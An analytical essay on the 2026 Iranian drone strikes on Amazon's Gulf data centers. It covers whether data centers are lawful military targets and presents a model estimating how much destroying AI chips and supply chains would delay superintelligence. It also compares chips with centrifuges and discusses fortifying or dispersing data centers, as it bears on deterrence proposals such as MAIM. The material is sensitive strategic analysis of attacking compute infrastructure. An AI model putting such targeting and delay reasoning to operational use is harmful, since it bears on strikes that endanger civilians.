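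Drones hit the two Emirati sites directly, and another struck close to the one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently. Its main storage service in the Emirates ran normally after the first strike but began to fail after the second, when two of the region's three zones were out of action. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reported at least 25 services disrupted and 34 degraded on 3 March. The affected customers included banks and payment companies.

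Amazon's repair estimates kept growing. On 2 March it expected recovery to take at least a day. By 30 April it expected several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company whose customers used the sites. On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the three Emirati zones, and that any data held only there was lost. It was still working on the rest of the Emirati region, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

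Iran kept attacking during these six and a half months, and repair crews had to work in a war zone, so the period does not show how long one drone can close a data center. *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's center in Bahrain at the beginning of April, in retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians. In July they claimed to have destroyed it again, this time with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that they called the July attack a reply to an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power station at Darkhovin. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed the July attack at the time.

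Iranian state television said the March attacks were meant to highlight the sites' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Amazon is a major Pentagon contractor, but The Intercept found it unclear whether these buildings were used for military work or whether losing them hindered any armed forces. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, think Iran also wanted to punish American companies and their Gulf customers, and to threaten more attacks. Around the beginning of April, Iran named eighteen technology companies as military targets, and an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran lost computing facilities too, when a strike on Tehran hit a data center belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank with long-standing ties to the armed forces.

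These attacks were acts of war, not attempts to enforce a ban on AI. Iran did not ask anyone to stop training models, and nobody has reported that Amazon was training advanced models at the sites Iran hit. The attacks had little visible success as coercion. In July, Kamiar reported a tenth consecutive day of direct fighting between Iran and the United States, and Iran was warning that it would hit more infrastructure in the region if the Americans kept bombing Iranian infrastructure.

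The attacks show that a few drones can put a large data center out of use, and that the owner may need many months to replace it. They are much weaker evidence that such damage slows AI. Most of Amazon's customers in the region resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business reached record revenue in the quarter after the attacks, and that the company has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Bahrain and the Emirates have no nuclear weapons, so Iran could attack data centers there without the risk that anyone bombing American or Chinese ones would face.

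### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war governs how states fight and is separate from the UN Charter's rules on whether they may use force. A state can therefore break the Charter by starting a war and still choose lawful targets in it.

The law of war presumes that a building is civilian. To attack it, a state needs good reason to believe that the building contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and that damaging it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that whether a data center is a lawful target depends on what that particular facility is doing at the time. A data center reserved for the Pentagon would qualify, but one that served only shops and schools would not, even if its owner had military contracts elsewhere.

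Many cloud sites serve both military and civilian customers. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the dominant view among lawyers is that once a dual-use site contributes effectively to military action, the whole building can become a military objective. The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, and the attacker must take precautions to reduce that harm. In an article quoted by The Intercept, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt argue that if an attacker can limit a strike to the part of a data center that holds military servers, it must do so.

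A data center that runs an air force's targeting software is probably a military objective, even if it also runs the country's payment system and stores its hospital records. But if the air force can switch to a backup within an hour, destroying the building brings little military advantage, while the hospitals may lose their records permanently. An attack could then be disproportionate even though the target is military. Lawyers disagree about how much of this indirect harm counts and whether erased data is damage to a civilian object.

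An attacker often cannot find out what a cloud site is doing, and sometimes the company that owns it does not know either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a military that puts its systems on shared commercial servers may itself create a legal problem, because sharing them makes an attack more likely and more harmful to civilians. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly blames Washington for turning Gulf data centers into dual-use sites. Outsiders do not know what ran on Amazon's servers on 1 March, so they cannot say whether Iran's attack was lawful. The Bank Sepah strike raises the different question of whether banks are lawful targets because they help to pay for wars. The more common view is that this contribution is too indirect, but the United States holds that an enemy's war-sustaining economic activity can be a target.

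These rules are poorly suited to strikes meant to stop superintelligence. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data center could become targetable if it was training a language model used in military operations. But a forbidden training run at a private company is not military action. An attacker could argue that the company's government meant to use the finished AI as a weapon, since an object's intended use also counts under the law. This argument is reasonable if the attacker fears domination by a rival state, which is the assumption behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It hardly applies if the attacker fears an AI that nobody will control, because such an AI would not help an enemy fight.

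### How much time an attacker could gain

A quantitative model published online in 2026 estimates how long destroying AI chips would delay the United States or China in reaching two milestones: an AI that can do AI research better than people, and superintelligence.

Both milestones are amounts of "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the calculations, effective compute doubles with the same chips. The estimate uses a published forecast of the world's supply of AI chips, divided between countries using data on existing clusters. China has about 14 percent of the supply at present and 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming export controls tighten. The rate at which algorithms improve comes from a second published forecast and depends partly on compute, because researchers need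 chips for experiments. The last step is to remove some of the chips and calculate how much later the country would reach each milestone.

| Strikes | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centers | Very little delay, even if 90% of present compute is lost |
| Minimal | The chip supply chain | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
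| Medium | Both | Peak delay not much longer, but later attacks still have an effect |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of all new compute every month | The longest delay |

In these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. Over the full range of dates, the author roughly estimates a delay of one to five years.

The first result comes from how fast countries are adding chips. In an invented example, a country has 100 units of compute and its stock multiplies by 2.5 each year, so it adds 150 units in the first year and 375 in the second. An attacker destroys 90 of the original 100. If the new chips still arrive on schedule, the country has 160 units after one year instead of 250, which puts it about six months behind. After two years it has 535 instead of 625 and is only about two months behind, because most of its compute by then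 was added after the attack.

For the same reason, an attacker gains more by cutting off future chips than by destroying present ones. But this works best early, because a developer close to superintelligence has already installed most of the chips it needs, and losing next year's supply makes little difference. Attacking its data centers as well makes it depend on new chips again, so the combined attack stays useful for longer.

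Repeated attacks cause the most delay because their effects multiply. If damage to the supply chain removed 90 percent of new chips and later strikes destroyed 90 percent of the rest, only 1 percent would be put to use. Losing the last few percent also hurts research more than losing the first few, because researchers give up their most valuable experiments last. However, an attacker would have to keep bombing another great power month after month, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary war.

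Even then, the defender keeps its algorithms and goes on improving them. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cited, better algorithms alone would take a little over two years to make up for the loss of 90% of its chips. Having fewer chips would slow this progress by limiting experiments, which the author takes into account. But in the last year before superintelligence, AI would be doing much of the research itself, so progress would start from a much faster pace. This is the main reason late attacks gain less than three years of delay.

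The defender can also use its remaining chips better. The author considers a government that gives the leading company nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of everything built later, all for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. Suppose the leading company starts with 20 of the country's 100 units and uses 37 percent of them to serve customers, as the author assumes at first, which leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack then destroys 90 of the 100 units. If the company lost 90 percent of its own chips and kept dividing the rest the same way, it would have about 1.3 units for research. If the government instead gives it nine of the ten surviving units, it has 71 percent of its original research compute. After a smaller attack that destroyed half of the country's chips, it would have 45 units, more than three times its original research compute. Chips scattered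 among many owners would be less useful than a single large cluster, so this arithmetic somewhat overstates the defender's recovery.

### What the estimates depend on

The short delay estimates assume that the defender wants to keep racing and can pay for it. The author concedes that investors and insurers might refuse to finance data centers that have just been bombed. If private building stopped and the government did not replace it, the country in the example above would still have 10 units after two years instead of 535. Slower progress in algorithms would also lengthen the delay. The calculation covers only chips and leaves out any loss of staff, electricity or political support. However, it also assumes that the attack succeeds. Destroying 90 percent of a superpower's compute would mean hitting several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, and a real attack would probably miss many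 of them.

These figures would not matter if a government gave up after the first strike, or never began for fear of one. The estimates concern what Glenn Snyder called deterrence by denial, but deterrence can also work through punishment. They do weaken the case for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on a rival's ability to make the project fail. The author thinks cyberattacks or economic sanctions might discourage an AI project at less risk, though nobody has measured how well they would work.

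The results also apply poorly to a small country outside a treaty. The United States and China can replace lost chips because they make them or can obtain them in bulk. A country that had smuggled in a few thousand chips could not easily get more if the treaty's members controlled the factories, so one successful strike might end its project. The proposals by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are therefore more plausible against such a country than against the United States or China, which would lead the coalition.

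A delay of one to three years is similar to many estimates for the 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment plants. It might still be valuable to someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone next year, particularly if researchers could use the time to make AI safer. The author doubts they could use it well. A bombed government would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military supervision, and would have more reason to hurry and less reason to negotiate. The Osirak raid had a similar effect on Iraq's nuclear programme.

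Strikes are also hard to time, because they achieve most when AI development is at an early stage, when there is the least evidence that it is dangerous enough to justify them. Kreps and Fuhrmann found the same pattern in the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities they studied. The author thinks a Chinese attack on American compute would be close to impossible, since China would have to destroy far more sites than the United States would, with forces less able to reach them. China also depends on Nvidia's chips, bought or smuggled, so damaging the American supply chain would slow its own projects.

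### Chips compared with centrifuges

Hernandez's commenter thought the nuclear ban worked because fissile material was a bottleneck, and advocates of an AI treaty hope that chips can be one too. Chips are a better bottleneck than fissile material in some ways and a worse one in others.

| | Centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A small plant fits underground, but handling uranium leaves traces | A large site is easy to see, but its work is not |
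| Suppliers | Many workshops can make the parts, and Iran makes its own machines | TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips |
| Replacement | Iran took over seven years to go from 164 to about 19,000 | Quick for a rich buyer if suppliers will sell, very slow if they refuse |
| Civilian use | Fuel for power stations, which most countries can import | Banking, medicine, shopping and most other businesses |
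| Amount needed | Fixed by physics | Falls as algorithms improve |

The strongest argument for enforcing a ban through chips is that they come from only a few suppliers, which export controls can exploit without military strikes. Iran could rebuild after sabotage because it had learned to make centrifuges itself, but few countries could learn to make advanced chips in the same time.

The visibility of data centers is only a limited advantage. Vogt and Kollars describe the buildings as nondescript warehouses from the outside, and there are more than ten thousand of them. One that trains a leading model stands out because it uses so much electricity, and Vogt and Kollars expect a single training run to need a gigawatt soon. But outsiders still cannot see what its chips are doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, raises this as an objection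 to MAIM. With centrifuges, the difficulty is usually finding the plant, since inspectors who get inside can take samples and measure how far the uranium has been enriched.

Civilian use makes chips much harder to ban and to bomb. Few people outside Iran's nuclear industry noticed when the centrifuges at Natanz stopped, while the loss of two sites in the Emirates interrupted payments within hours. Bombing data centers would harm many people uninvolved in the forbidden project, which makes an attack harder to justify under the rule of proportionality. It would also turn those people's governments and employers against the enforcer.

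The most serious weakness of a limit on compute is that it becomes less strict every year unless somebody lowers it, because training an equally capable model takes less and less compute. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about as much separation work today as it did in 1945, so nuclear inspectors can keep using the same thresholds.

Enriched uranium and trained models can both outlast the machines that made them. Iran's highly enriched uranium may have survived the June 2025 strikes that wrecked its centrifuges. A trained model is easier to preserve, because its owner can copy the weights to another country before an attack. Amazon customers who had copies elsewhere recovered their data, while those who had none lost it permanently. Bombing data centers can interrupt training, but it is therefore unlikely to destroy a finished model.

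### Dispersal, concrete and air defences

The Emirates had planned one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres. That would power roughly 2.5 to 3.6 million chips, at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming its first part, Stargate UAE, as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says officials now expect to spread most of the project over several sites. They are considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Other likely measures include blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, electronic jamming, and interceptors against drones and missiles.

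G42, the Emirati company in charge, says that work is going ahead as planned, and the sources expect the first gigawatt to stay in place, with some added protection. Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost or how long they would take. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI, which was expected to use a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. That may have more to do with finances than with the attacks. Vogt and Kollars report that investors are still funding very large data centers in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

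American companies have so far chosen sites mainly for cheap electricity. About two-thirds of the new data centers planned in the United States are in rural areas. Hendrycks and colleagues favor such locations because a strike there would endanger fewer people. The companies are also concentrating more of their chips in a few very large campuses. Vogt and Kollars think that locating these campuses on a great power's own territory will protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks, but they want defence planners to prepare for sabotage and strikes.

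The Emirati plans work against MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that states would agree not to fortify data centers, so that each could keep threatening the others' projects. The Emirates have an ordinary reason to fortify theirs, because Iran has already bombed two data centers in the country. Any state within range of a hostile neighbour's drones could give the same reason, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a bunker built to protect bank records from one built to hide a forbidden training run. Spreading chips over more sites would also give treaty inspectors more places to visit.
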